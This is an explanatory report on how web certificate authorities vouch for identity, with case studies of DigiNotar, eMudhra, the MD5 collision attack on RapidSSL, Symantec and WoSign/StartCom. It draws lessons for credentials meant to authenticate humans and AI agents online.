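# Lessons from certificate authority failures for authenticating humans and AI agents online

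## How certificates vouch for identity online

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. A public key is a long number that anyone can use to check signatures. Websites have used certificates since about 1996 to show browsers that they have reached the requested address and not an impostor on the network. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks who controls a name and signs certificates saying so. If a browser does not recognise the CA that signed a certificate, it shows the visitor a warning or an error page. Engineers call this system of keys, CAs, software and rules the web public key infrastructure, or Web PKI.

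The browser follows a default-deny rule, which treats a person, agent or item as unverified and refuses it until it shows an accepted credential. People online have mostly not faced such a rule. They could open an account, post a comment or join a call without proving much, and other users presumed they were human. Some writers now want to reverse that presumption. In *Assume Everyone Is AI Until Proven Otherwise*, Kwok (2026) argues for proof that a user is a unique human, without revealing which one. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Humanity Protocol, a company that issues such proofs.

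### Why default-deny has become attractive

Websites used to rely on small obstacles, such as distorted-text puzzles, phone numbers and uploaded photos of identity cards, to tell whether a user was human. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes how these checks failed. Language models solve many of the puzzles, image generators produce convincing identity documents, and voice and video filters let a caller impersonate someone else live. An employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a new logo after an online backlash. One analysis attributed 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours to automated accounts, though estimates varied.

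DiResta distinguishes two problems. The first is that one operator can run a thousand convincing agents (programs that act online on someone's behalf), so the number of reviews, petition signatures or consultation responses no longer shows how many people are behind them. The second is that an agent's operator can be so hard to find that nobody is held accountable for what the agent does.

Fakes also cast doubt on real media. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes politicians and police dismissing photos and videos as fake, a tactic that works because fakes are now so common. A credential attached to a genuine file might rebut such claims, but credentials are easily lost. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes a North American newsroom that tried C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a picture. The newsroom's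 photo-import software stripped the record out, and after the vendor fixed that, the publishing system removed it instead. A strict default-deny rule would treat those authentic photographs as unverified.

Under default-deny, the relying party (the person, website or program deciding whether to accept a credential) checks who signed the credential instead of judging whether a voice or text seems human. This makes the relying party dependent on issuers, the bodies that sign credentials for websites, people or agents.

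DiResta, who helped propose privacy-protecting personhood credentials in 2024, reports that Humanity Protocol's founder admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had issued roughly nine million IDs but had verified only about one million of the holders as human. DiResta wants much of the internet to stay open to unverified users, partly because every credential scheme gives power to some issuer. Schemes for verifying personhood or AI agents are still too new to have much of a record, while web certificates have a record of three decades.

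### One connection, step by step

Suppose somebody runs a shop at the invented address shop.example, and a customer opens it in a browser.

1. Before any customer arrives, the shop's operator generates a key pair: two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
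2. The operator sends the public key to a CA and asks for a certificate for shop.example. The CA carries out domain validation, an automated check that whoever asks for a certificate controls the domain name. It may, for example, ask the operator to place a random value on the site. If the check succeeds, the CA signs a certificate containing the name, the public key, and a start and an end date.
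3. The CA does not make this signature with its most valuable key, the root key, which it keeps offline in a physically secure place. It uses the key of an intermediate certificate, by which a root lets another key sign certificates in its turn.
4. The customer's browser connects, and the server sends back the shop's certificate together with the intermediate certificate.
5. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the customer asked for, as Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, describe. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) lists the other basic checks. The certificate must still be within its dates, its signature must verify under the intermediate's public key, the intermediate's signature must verify under the root's public key, and the browser must already trust that root.
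6. The server uses its private key to sign a record of the opening exchange. Anyone can copy a certificate, so this last signature is what shows that the server holds the matching key. The two sides then encrypt everything they send.

The root's public key is a trust anchor, a key that software accepts without further proof and from which all other trust derives. Browsers, operating systems and programming libraries each have a built-in list of trust anchors, called a root store. A root certificate is signed only with its own private key, so no cryptographic check can tell a good root from a bad one, and the company that made the software has to decide which roots to trust.

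Mis-issuance means signing a certificate that is false or breaks the rules, whether through an attack, by mistake or on purpose. Revocation means declaring a certificate invalid before its expiry date. Distrust means removing a CA from a root store so that software stops accepting its certificates. Browsers look for evidence that a CA has recorded a certificate in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. They also try in various ways to learn whether a certificate has been revoked.

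### What the padlock proves

When all the checks succeed, many browsers show a padlock. It means that the connection is encrypted and that the server holds a key which a CA has tied to that domain name. The CA checked that the applicant controlled the name, which doesn't prove rightful ownership. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) points out that an attacker who takes over a domain through fraud or phishing would also pass domain validation.

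Some certificates also name an organisation. To issue one, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, the CA looks up the organisation's name and address in a government register or another reliable source and confirms that the person asking acts for it. Visitors can then see who runs the site, though a swindler with a registered company could still obtain such a certificate.

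Most users think the browser's padlock icon means more than a secure connection. *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, found that only 11% took the padlock to mean connection security alone. Another 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. When shown a mock-up of an unfamiliar shop, 74% of respondents said they would probably go on with their order if the padlock was present, compared with 50% if there was no icon. The researchers caution that people may think harder about a padlock in a survey than while browsing. Still, users infer much more than an issuer checks, and a badge reading "verified human" would invite the same mistake, since a real and distinct person can also be a fraudster.

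### Who makes and enforces the rules

Certificate authorities (CAs) check applicants and sign their certificates. Some CAs are businesses, some belong to governments, and one of the largest, Let's Encrypt, is a non-profit that issues certificates for free. One participant told Grindal and colleagues that in the first decade, CAs issued certificates without any rules.

The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of CAs and software makers in which website operators and ordinary users have no seats. It grew out of a 2005 meeting in New York called by Comodo, then one of the larger CAs. According to someone who was there, the aim was to get rid of the cheap domain-validated certificates that were undercutting established firms. The Forum's main rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, took effect in July 2012, after a series of security incidents. In 2023, by Grindal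 and colleagues' count, 55 CAs and 11 browser vendors had votes, and a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the browser vendors.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* state in their opening section that they become mandatory for certificate authorities (CAs) only when software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Enforcement falls to the browser root programmes, the teams at Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that decide which CAs to include in their root stores. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires that a root's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of keeping it, and warns that Google may remove a CA that breaks the policy.

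How much power this gives the browsers is debatable. Grindal and colleagues think they must negotiate, because users who see too many warnings will switch to a laxer browser. But when the small group that controls the root stores agrees on something, the CAs comply. The same paper describes a 2019 vote on cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. All seven participating browsers voted for the cut, but it failed because only 35% of the participating CAs did. Apple imposed the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. The Forum has since agreed to much larger cuts. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

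For routine oversight, root programmes require each CA to undergo an independent audit, usually under the WebTrust or ETSI standards, and large accounting firms such as EY and PwC carry out some of these audits, according to *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2021). Traditional audit reports show that the auditor was satisfied, but they give only limited visibility into a CA's controls and how the auditor tested them, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require website CAs to obtain a second, detailed report covering the tests, their results and any deficiencies. Mozilla generally expects to read these detailed reports only when it has a reason to, such as an incident.

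### Why the weakest issuer matters most

Almost any trusted CA can sign a certificate for almost any name. Durumeric and colleagues give the example of a German university that holds a trusted signing certificate. A browser running the basic checks will accept the university's certificate for google.com as readily as one from Google's own CA. When they scanned the public internet in 2012 and 2013, they found 1,832 CA certificates held by 683 organisations, including museums, libraries and religious institutions. Only seven of those certificates had a technical limit on the names they could sign for.

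A domain owner can publish a CAA record that lists which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) describes it as a restriction on issuance, which means the CA has to look up the record and obey it. CAs have been required to do so since 2017, but a hacked or dishonest CA can skip this step without the browser detecting it.

Browsers don't give extra weight to certificates from large issuers either. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) counted 302,116 certificates from Let's Encrypt, 203,436 from Google Trust Services and 37,690 from Amazon, the third largest. Fina, a Croatian CA discussed on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, had only about 201 unexpired certificates. Microsoft trusted it, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Most Windows users had little use for Fina's certificates, but its signing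 key could put all of those users at risk. Purushothaman and colleagues found roots from 133 organisations in Microsoft's store, 59 in Apple's and 55 in Mozilla's, so a person's exposure depends on which software they choose, though few people would think of that as a choice about trust.

A little arithmetic shows how the risk adds up. Let *n* be the number of issuers and *p* the chance that any one of them fails seriously in a given year. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If failures are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is

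1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 150 issuers each had a 0.2% chance of serious failure per year (invented figures), the chance of at least one failing in a given year would be about 26% (1 − 0.998^150). Over ten years, it would rise to about 95%. Each issuer sounds very safe, with one serious failure expected every 500 years, but the whole system should expect one every three or four years. Halving either the number of issuers or the failure rate of each would lower the yearly chance to about 14%.

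CA failures are not independent. CAs run similar software, sign certificates for one another and use auditors from the same few firms, and an attacker who has broken into one may try the same method on the next. With the same invented figures, the yearly chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all 150 always failed together, to 30%, if no two ever failed in the same year. Shared weaknesses lower this chance, but they also mean that when failures do happen, several happen at once. Some CAs are also less well defended than others, and an attacker who can choose among them will look for the weakest.

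### Kinds of evidence

Public incident reports give the most detail about actual failures. In August 2026 Google told SECOM, a Japanese CA, that a certificate SECOM had signed had brought another organisation's CAs into Chrome's root store without permission, and asked for a public account. SECOM's report on Mozilla's bug tracker (2026) gives the sequence of events to the minute. But the CA at fault usually writes the report, and only after someone has noticed the failure. *Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market*, whose conclusion Schneier quotes in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, lists the concealment of security incidents among the market's failures.

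Researchers can isolate a cause through experiments, such as attacking a check or showing users a mock-up. These experiments show what is possible under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how often it happens elsewhere.

Grindal and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found the share of new certificates with errors fell from more than 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. The study counted errors visible in the certificate itself, so a correctly formatted certificate held by an impostor would count as error-free.

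Field trials test a credential with real users, but the participants have usually volunteered, and criminals have little reason to attack a system that does not yet protect anything valuable. Design proposals, which make up much of the writing on credentials for people and AI agents, can specify exactly what a system would guarantee, but those guarantees generally assume that the issuer keeps its keys safe and follows its own rules.

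## Case reports: certificate authorities whose signing keys were compromised

Anyone who can make a browser-trusted CA's key sign whatever they like can impersonate almost any website. Some attackers have gained this power by breaking into such a CA's network and running its signing software. Some trusted CAs have also generated keys that were easy to guess, or kept using an algorithm that mathematicians had broken, so attackers could have gained the same power without breaking in.

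### DigiNotar: intruders at the controls

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that sold website certificates and also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme. In the summer of 2011, intruders took control of its signing systems. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and within a week its chief executive wrote up the interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). Fox-IT published a longer report in 2012.

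The intruders got in on 17 June through DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software, and from there reached the servers that signed certificates. DigiNotar kept those servers in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but there were strong signs that they were accessible from its management network. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to guess by brute force. Fox-IT found no antivirus protection on the machines it examined, and the most critical servers held malicious software that antivirus programs would normally detect.

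DigiNotar stored its private keys in hardware security modules, devices that make signatures without releasing the key. This gave little protection, because the intruders could use DigiNotar's own software to sign with the keys without copying them. Fox-IT recovered a script, written in a specialised language for certificate software, that was meant to make the CA sign certificates that had already been requested.

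According to Fox-IT's final report, the intruders produced their first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, when a routine daily check turned up 128 of them. They revoked those at once, found 129 more the next day and another 75 by 27 July, but did not tell the browser makers or the public. A false certificate for google.com, also dated 10 July, was still valid. Staff could not revoke it because its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records and they did not know it existed.

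Somebody began using that certificate on a large scale on 4 August. At the end of the month, a user in Iran wrote on a Google forum that Chrome had warned him about it. Chrome could do this because it had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to sign for Google's sites. Hardly any other website had this protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, nearly six weeks after its staff had discovered the intrusion.

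Many browsers of the time checked with the CA on each new connection that the certificate was still valid, so DigiNotar's server logs give a rough measure of exposure. Around 300,000 different IP addresses requested the status of the false Google certificate, and more than 99% of them were in Iran. The measure is rough because one address can serve many people and some software did not make these checks. Prins concluded that the aim was probably to intercept private communications in Iran. Anyone positioned between those users and Google could read their email and steal their login cookies, which would still work after the certificate stopped being valid.

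The server that answered these queries normally returned "good" when it had no record of a serial number. So when the browser of a user under attack checked a certificate that DigiNotar had never knowingly issued, the server would report it as good. Staff changed the response for unknown serial numbers to "revoked" on 1 September.

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. Of these, 344 contained domain names, including those of Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA, Mossad and Britain's foreign intelligence service. The other 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", though Prins believed they were ordinary website certificates that could not sign others. He had no indication of further false certificates but could not exclude them. The intruders had deleted parts of the log files on several CA servers, and investigators found serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

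Two of those unexplained numbers were on the server that handled government certificates. The intruders had held administrator rights there too, although Fox-IT found no proof that they had issued anything from it. The Dutch government decided not to rely on that lack of proof. In the early hours of 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the state was withdrawing its trust in DigiNotar and taking over its operations. The tax office, the vehicle registry and DigiD, the system Dutch citizens use to log in to public services, all depended on DigiNotar certificates, and replacing them took time. To keep public services running, the government asked Microsoft to delay its update blocking DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and Microsoft did so by a week. Windows computers there therefore accepted DigiNotar certificates for an extra week, even though the government had withdrawn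 its trust. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

One of the intruders' scripts contained a Persian slogan, roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same words had appeared after a breach in March 2011 at Comodo, a much larger CA. There, the attacker took over the account of a reseller in southern Europe that could approve certificate requests, and obtained nine certificates for addresses belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. The attacker did not touch Comodo's own keys or servers. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the nine certificates and warned the browser makers, who blocked them individually. It could list exactly what the attacker had obtained, which was a great advantage over DigiNotar, and it kept its place in the root stores.

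### eMudhra: private keys anyone could guess

eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers trusted. On 17 October 2026 a researcher who signs himself Wayne told the company and the browser makers that he had the private keys of eight of its intermediates, six for websites and two for signing software. He proved it by signing a short message, "We have a problem here", with each of the keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website set up to explain the incident, anyone could check those signatures against the public certificates.

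Wayne had not broken into anything. The private keys were small whole numbers, and he had worked them out from the certificates.

These were elliptic-curve keys. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a large set of points together with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everybody uses the same published starting point, *G*. The private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is the point

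*Q* = *d* × *G*

which means *G* added to itself until there are *d* copies. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick. Nobody knows a practical way to get from *Q* back to *d*, provided that *d* is a huge random number.

A toy curve shows what happens when it isn't. Take the equation *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, keep only the remainders after dividing by 17, and let *G* be the point (5, 1). Repeated addition gives:

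- 1 × *G* = (5, 1)
- 2 × *G* = (6, 3)
- 3 × *G* = (10, 6)
- 4 × *G* = (3, 1)

If a certificate contains the public key (3, 1), an attacker who works down this list finds a match on the fourth line and knows that the private key is 4. Any key on the toy curve could be found this way because the curve is so small. eMudhra used a standard curve called P-384, which has about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible private keys, far too many to try one by one. Even the best known shortcut would need around 6 × 10⁵⁷ steps. But an attacker who counts up from 1 reaches 4 on the fourth step however large the curve is.

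Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered eight of eMudhra's private keys by trying small numbers. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, and his laptop found them all in less than a second. Each fitted in a single byte, which can take only 256 values, whereas a proper key would have filled 48 bytes with random data. He points out that nothing about the certificates looks wrong. The point 4 × *G* on P-384 is a valid public key and passes every check of structure and encoding, so the only way to detect the weakness is to try small private keys.

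### How a rehearsal produced the weak keys

CAs create important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure that produces the keys inside a hardware security module. eMudhra held this ceremony on 30 April 2025. Some of its customers needed certificates issued from data centres in the United States or Europe, so the company planned to move the new keys there. Moving a key means encrypting it, carrying it to another module and decrypting it inside that module. eMudhra added a rehearsal of those steps to the ceremony.

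Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanations from Mozilla's bug tracker. The module first generated sound keys. A script then encrypted each one, decrypted it and imported it again, which left two objects in the module with the same label but different data. Staff did not realise that the data differed. They prepared the certificate requests from the re-imported objects, and eMudhra's root signed the requests. A Czech report by Krčmář, *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, identifies the fault as a bug in eMudhra's Python script that cut each key to one byte.

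Outsiders have been unable to verify much of this. eMudhra first described the weak keys as a second pair that the faulty code had generated, but later told Google they were re-imported copies. By early November the company had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate but had not published the script. Hochstein notes that the customers' requirement and the rehearsal were both security measures themselves.

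eMudhra also sent the requests to Sectigo, a large CA formerly called Comodo, for cross-signing. In cross-signing, a second CA issues its own certificate for the same key, so that software which trusts only the second CA will accept the key too. Sectigo signed all eight in May 2025. Each weak key therefore had two certificates leading to two different roots, and a program that had never trusted eMudhra could still accept a forgery by way of Sectigo. Removing eMudhra's root did not close that second route.

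The company said that only one of the eight intermediates was ever used. This did not reduce the risk, because the unused ones could also sign forged certificates.

### Blocking in hours, and an exit in days

Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's announcement for Mozilla, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Firefox users did not have to update or restart anything. Other software makers followed over the next three days. Most of the dates for their responses come from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*.

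| Software | How the block reached users | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Chrome | Block list sent out by the browser maker | 17th |
| Apple devices | Apple's own revocation data | 19th |
| Microsoft platforms | Microsoft's own revocation data | 20th |
| Python's certifi, curl's list of roots, Go, Node.js | A new version that someone has to install | From the 19th |

eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said that the company revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery, and that there had been no breach. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website-certificate business. The business accounted for only 1% of the company's revenue, Srinivasan said, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. He complained that compliance had become costly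 and blamed social media for amplifying the affair.

eMudhra then revoked eight more intermediates whose keys nobody had shown to be weak, bringing the total to 16. These used RSA, a different signature algorithm, and the company found no shortened keys among them. But Krčmář reports that sensitive parts of the keys had passed through an ordinary computer's memory on their way between hardware modules, so eMudhra could not prove that it had always handled them safely. Some of these intermediates had been issuing certificates to customers, who had to replace them. Microsoft also withdrew its trust, according to the headline of iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

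Google had removed one eMudhra root from Chrome's list immediately and kept another under review. In the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), it announced that Chrome would reject certificates under the second root if they first appeared in public logs after 16 November. Google made this decision because eMudhra's answers about its key handling had not convincingly ruled out further risk. It did not claim to have found another weak key. It seems that once an issuer has lost control of some keys, it has to prove that the rest are safe.

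As in the Netherlands in 2011, public services depended on the failed CA. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the tracker entry for the incident, links to reports that two Indian government sites, one for small business registration and one for a telecommunications standards body, would no longer load because the connection was not secure. India's IT ministry set up a special team to investigate but called the effect in India "very limited" and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering, according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026). CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, was more worried and warned that attackers with the keys might impersonate websites, intercept traffic or pass off malware as a trusted publisher's software.

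### The software that stayed exposed

Up-to-date browsers were safe from the forgeries, and probably had been all along. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari require evidence that a website certificate is in the public Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. The logs held no website certificates from these intermediates for the period before the discovery, so these browsers would have rejected a forged one.

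Most other software had neither protection. Helme lists curl (a widely used download tool), the programming languages Python, Node, Go and Java, and the many package managers and scripts that rely on them. By default, these programs trust a list of roots stored on the machine and do not check for evidence of CT logging or whether a certificate has been revoked. Neither eMudhra's own revocation nor the browsers' block lists therefore had any effect on them. They needed a new list of roots or a software update.

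The consequences could be worse than a forged web page. Many developers install tools by downloading a script and running it immediately, often with full control of the machine, and only the website's certificate shows where the script came from. An attacker on the network with a forged certificate could substitute their own script. Automated systems that build and publish software run the same risk, and they usually hold passwords and signing keys for other systems. AI agents commonly reach the web through these same languages and libraries, so even an agent that checks certificates may be applying the weakest rules in use.

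Finding every copy of the old lists is hard. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security company Sonatype, told Greig that dozens of products carry their own copies, that each may need a separate update, and that most organisations have no inventory of them. He expected older releases, forgotten containers and embedded devices to stay out of date longest. An outdated program that ignores revocation could keep accepting the original intermediates until April 2040, when they were due to expire.

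Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, looked for signs of attack. On 21 October it began recording suspicious connections in Pingora, the program that passes traffic between visitors and its customers' servers. In about a week it logged some 22,000 attempted connections that used the weak keys. Cloudflare published the results on 30 October in *4 real?* (2026), and a Russian report, Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026), gives the main figures.

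Hardly any of these attempts looked criminal. About two-thirds went to test sites set up for checking defences, and nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently forged certificates for themselves. Around 160 involved certificates for somebody else's domain, including names connected with household devices. Even these seemed to be installed on the servers, with no sign that anyone was intercepting traffic. One forged certificate was dated less than an hour after the flaw became public in Mozilla's tracker, so anyone who needed days to update would have finished well after the first forgeries appeared.

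Cloudflare's findings are weak evidence that nobody attacked anyone, because the company started looking after the news was out and saw only connections that passed through its own systems. It would not have seen an attack on a hotel's wireless network or inside one country's telephone company. Cloudflare itself warned that targeted interception is harder to detect than a mass attack.

Cloudflare also measured patching. It used its pages that test whether a visitor is a bot to run about 50 million checks of whether the visitor's software still accepted the weak keys. Current browsers mostly rejected them. Among apps that display web pages through WebView, Android's built-in component, roughly 30 to 40% still accepted them. In traffic from large networks, where many visitors were automated programs, more than half of the checks found that the keys were still accepted. These percentages do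 not describe the internet as a whole, because pages that test for bots get an unusual number of them. Antipov also reports that patching started quickly and then slowed markedly.

Cloudflare did much better with its own systems. It started with the most critical ones on 19 October. It used AI to search its source code for other programs at risk, which took four hours, and had fixed everything high-priority by 30 October. Few organisations that run these programs have comparable staff or tools.

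### When the signature algorithm itself breaks

*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers in 2008 obtained a working CA certificate from an issuer. The issuer had not lost control of its machines, as DigiNotar did, or mishandled its keys, as eMudhra did.

To sign a certificate, a CA computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and signs the hash. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. MD5, an old method of computing hashes, was supposed to make such pairs impossible to find. Chinese researchers found the first pairs in 2004, but several CAs were still using MD5 in 2008.

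The team chose RapidSSL, a cheap automated CA, and proceeded as follows.

1. They worked out what RapidSSL would write in a future certificate. It numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one six seconds after the request, so they could predict both the serial number and the dates.
2. They computed a matching pair, an ordinary website certificate with those predicted details and a CA certificate of their own design, both with the same MD5 hash. A cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles did the work in a day or two.
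3. They bought the website certificate at the chosen moment. If other customers' orders had moved the serial number on, they had to start again. The fourth attempt succeeded.
4. They copied RapidSSL's signature from the website certificate to the CA certificate.

The team could now sign certificates for any website, and all the major browsers would have accepted them. RapidSSL's private key was safe, its staff had followed procedure, and it had recorded one ordinary sale. The team had spent less than $700 on certificates. As a precaution, they had backdated their CA certificate to expire in 2004, so it would work only on a computer whose clock was wrong. RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, stopped using MD5 for these certificates within hours of the announcement. CAs must now also put at least 64 random bits in each serial number, so attackers can no longer predict the number, as this attack required.

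Attackers also exploited this weakness. In June 2012 Microsoft disclosed that Flame, spying software found mainly in the Middle East, carried a forged Microsoft certificate that let it pose as a Windows update. Its makers had forged the certificate with an MD5 collision, using a method that no researcher had published. Flame had been circulating for at least two years before the disclosure.

A broken signature algorithm is more dangerous than a careless CA because every CA that uses the algorithm fails at once, and removing one of them from a root store doesn't help. CT logs sign their receipts with the same families of algorithms, so an attacker who could forge a certificate might also forge the evidence that it had been logged.

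In late 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about methods now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discoveries, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures on web certificates are affected. Replacing the signature methods takes years because every root store, server and neglected device has to change.

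### What the audits missed

All three companies operated under some form of outside scrutiny. DigiNotar's CA servers shared one guessable password even though a security firm regularly tested and audited the company. Two independent audits missed eMudhra's weak keys, by the company's own account to the press, and Sectigo also received the requests and signed them. An auditor who compared RapidSSL's practice with the rules would have found little to object to, because the rules still allowed MD5.

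The eMudhra case suggests a reason. Auditors mostly examine whether a company has procedures and follows them, and eMudhra had approved its rehearsal in advance. Catching the mistake required a different kind of check. In less than a second, somebody could have compared the public key in each finished certificate with the one the hardware module first generated, or tried the first few hundred numbers as Helme did.

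People outside the companies made the decisive discoveries. An Iranian user whose browser could detect the false Google certificate exposed it, and Wayne, a researcher working alone, found the weakness in eMudhra's keys by trying small numbers on them. Those keys had been open to anyone for more than 17 months, and nobody knows whether Wayne was the first to look. A forger who avoided browsers and attacked only software that ignores the logs would have left nothing in the public record.

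DigiNotar's breach, too, would probably have stayed secret if the intruders had avoided Google's domains, since its managers had already kept quiet for weeks. Any failure rate calculated from published incident reports is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate how much higher the true rate is.

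## Case reports: authorities that broke the rules and how they lost trust

Browser makers have also removed CAs that no outsider had broken into. These CAs still controlled their keys, but the browser makers no longer trusted them to use the keys properly.

### Symantec: test certificates and unsupervised partners

Symantec, an American security company, had bought several of the oldest CAs and sold certificates under names such as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2015, more than 30% of all valid certificates came from Symantec, according to Google.

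In September 2015 Google noticed in the public CT logs a certificate for www.google.com that it had never requested. Symantec employees had issued it as a test. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces the practice back to 2009 and lists Google and the browser maker Opera among the organisations whose domains the employees had used without permission. No attack was discovered, but Symantec staff had access to the private keys. The company dismissed three people and published a "Final Report", which it had to revise twice as more certificates were found.

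On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring company, posted a new batch of suspicious Symantec certificates on Mozilla's public mailing list. They led to CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates on its behalf. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the record of overrides.

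Symantec relied on audits to supervise these partners, and most of the audits were poor. At Certsuperior, badly trained staff issued certificates over an insecure network, and its auditor was not licensed for the work until 2016. CrossCert had saved money by leaving some of Symantec's roots out of its audit, and Symantec discovered this only in 2017.

Mozilla counted 127 confirmed mis-issuances by CrossCert. Google's figure was at least 30,000, which seems to include every certificate the four partners had issued, not only those known to be mis-issued. The larger number still mattered because the partners' records were too unreliable to show which certificates had been properly issued.

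In March 2017 Google proposed gradually reducing the period for which it would accept Symantec certificates to nine months. Website owners objected on the forum where Google made the proposal. One complained that he could not work out when his site would break, and another accused Google of punishing innocent bystanders. Mozilla, meanwhile, let Symantec answer each charge. In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) reported dropping three of the charges for lack of evidence.

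The browser makers settled on a slower plan at the end of July. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec's old systems had to stop issuing certificates by 1 December 2017. Chrome would begin rejecting their oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018. Symantec chose to sell the business to DigiCert, another CA, instead of building new systems itself. Many website owners still waited until the last moment to replace their certificates. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not yet done so.

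### WoSign and StartCom: false dates and a hidden purchase

WoSign was a Chinese CA that offered free certificates. In June 2015 Stephen Schrauger asked it for a certificate for a medical school's web address, mistakenly added the university's main address, and got both. He then used his control of a personal page hosted by GitHub, the software-sharing site, to get a certificate for github.com. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* explains that WoSign's software let customers add any domain after passing the check for one. WoSign revoked the GitHub certificates the next day but did not investigate the cause. The fault remained for two more months, until an unrelated update removed it.

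According to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016), GitHub's security team reported the matter to Google on 17 August 2016. Google and Mozilla then investigated in public and found a worse problem involving backdated certificates. Browsers had stopped accepting certificates dated 2016 or later that used SHA-1, an ageing hash method. But a CA sets the date on the certificates it signs, so it could get around this rule by signing one in 2016 and dating it December 2015.

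Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes how investigators detected the backdating. They found 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff evidently approved certificates of this type by hand, since the times on the others fell within Chinese office hours, with a gap for lunch. The times on the 62 were spread across the day and night. Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from CT logs, which WoSign could not alter. These timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. WoSign admitted that the dates on those six were wrong but blamed a software bug. It also conceded that two certificates obtained by a researcher were misdated, but insisted that the rest were genuine.

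StartCom, an Israeli CA, issued a certificate dated the same Sunday to the Australian payments company Tyro. Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate had expired on 7 June 2016, and the new one appeared in the logs a day later. StartCom had been closed for a system upgrade on the Sunday in question. Israeli company records showed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015. WoSign had not disclosed this and had then denied it. StartCom's certificates had also begun to show a quirk of WoSign's software. Their serial numbers, written in base 16, always started with a digit from 1 to 6.

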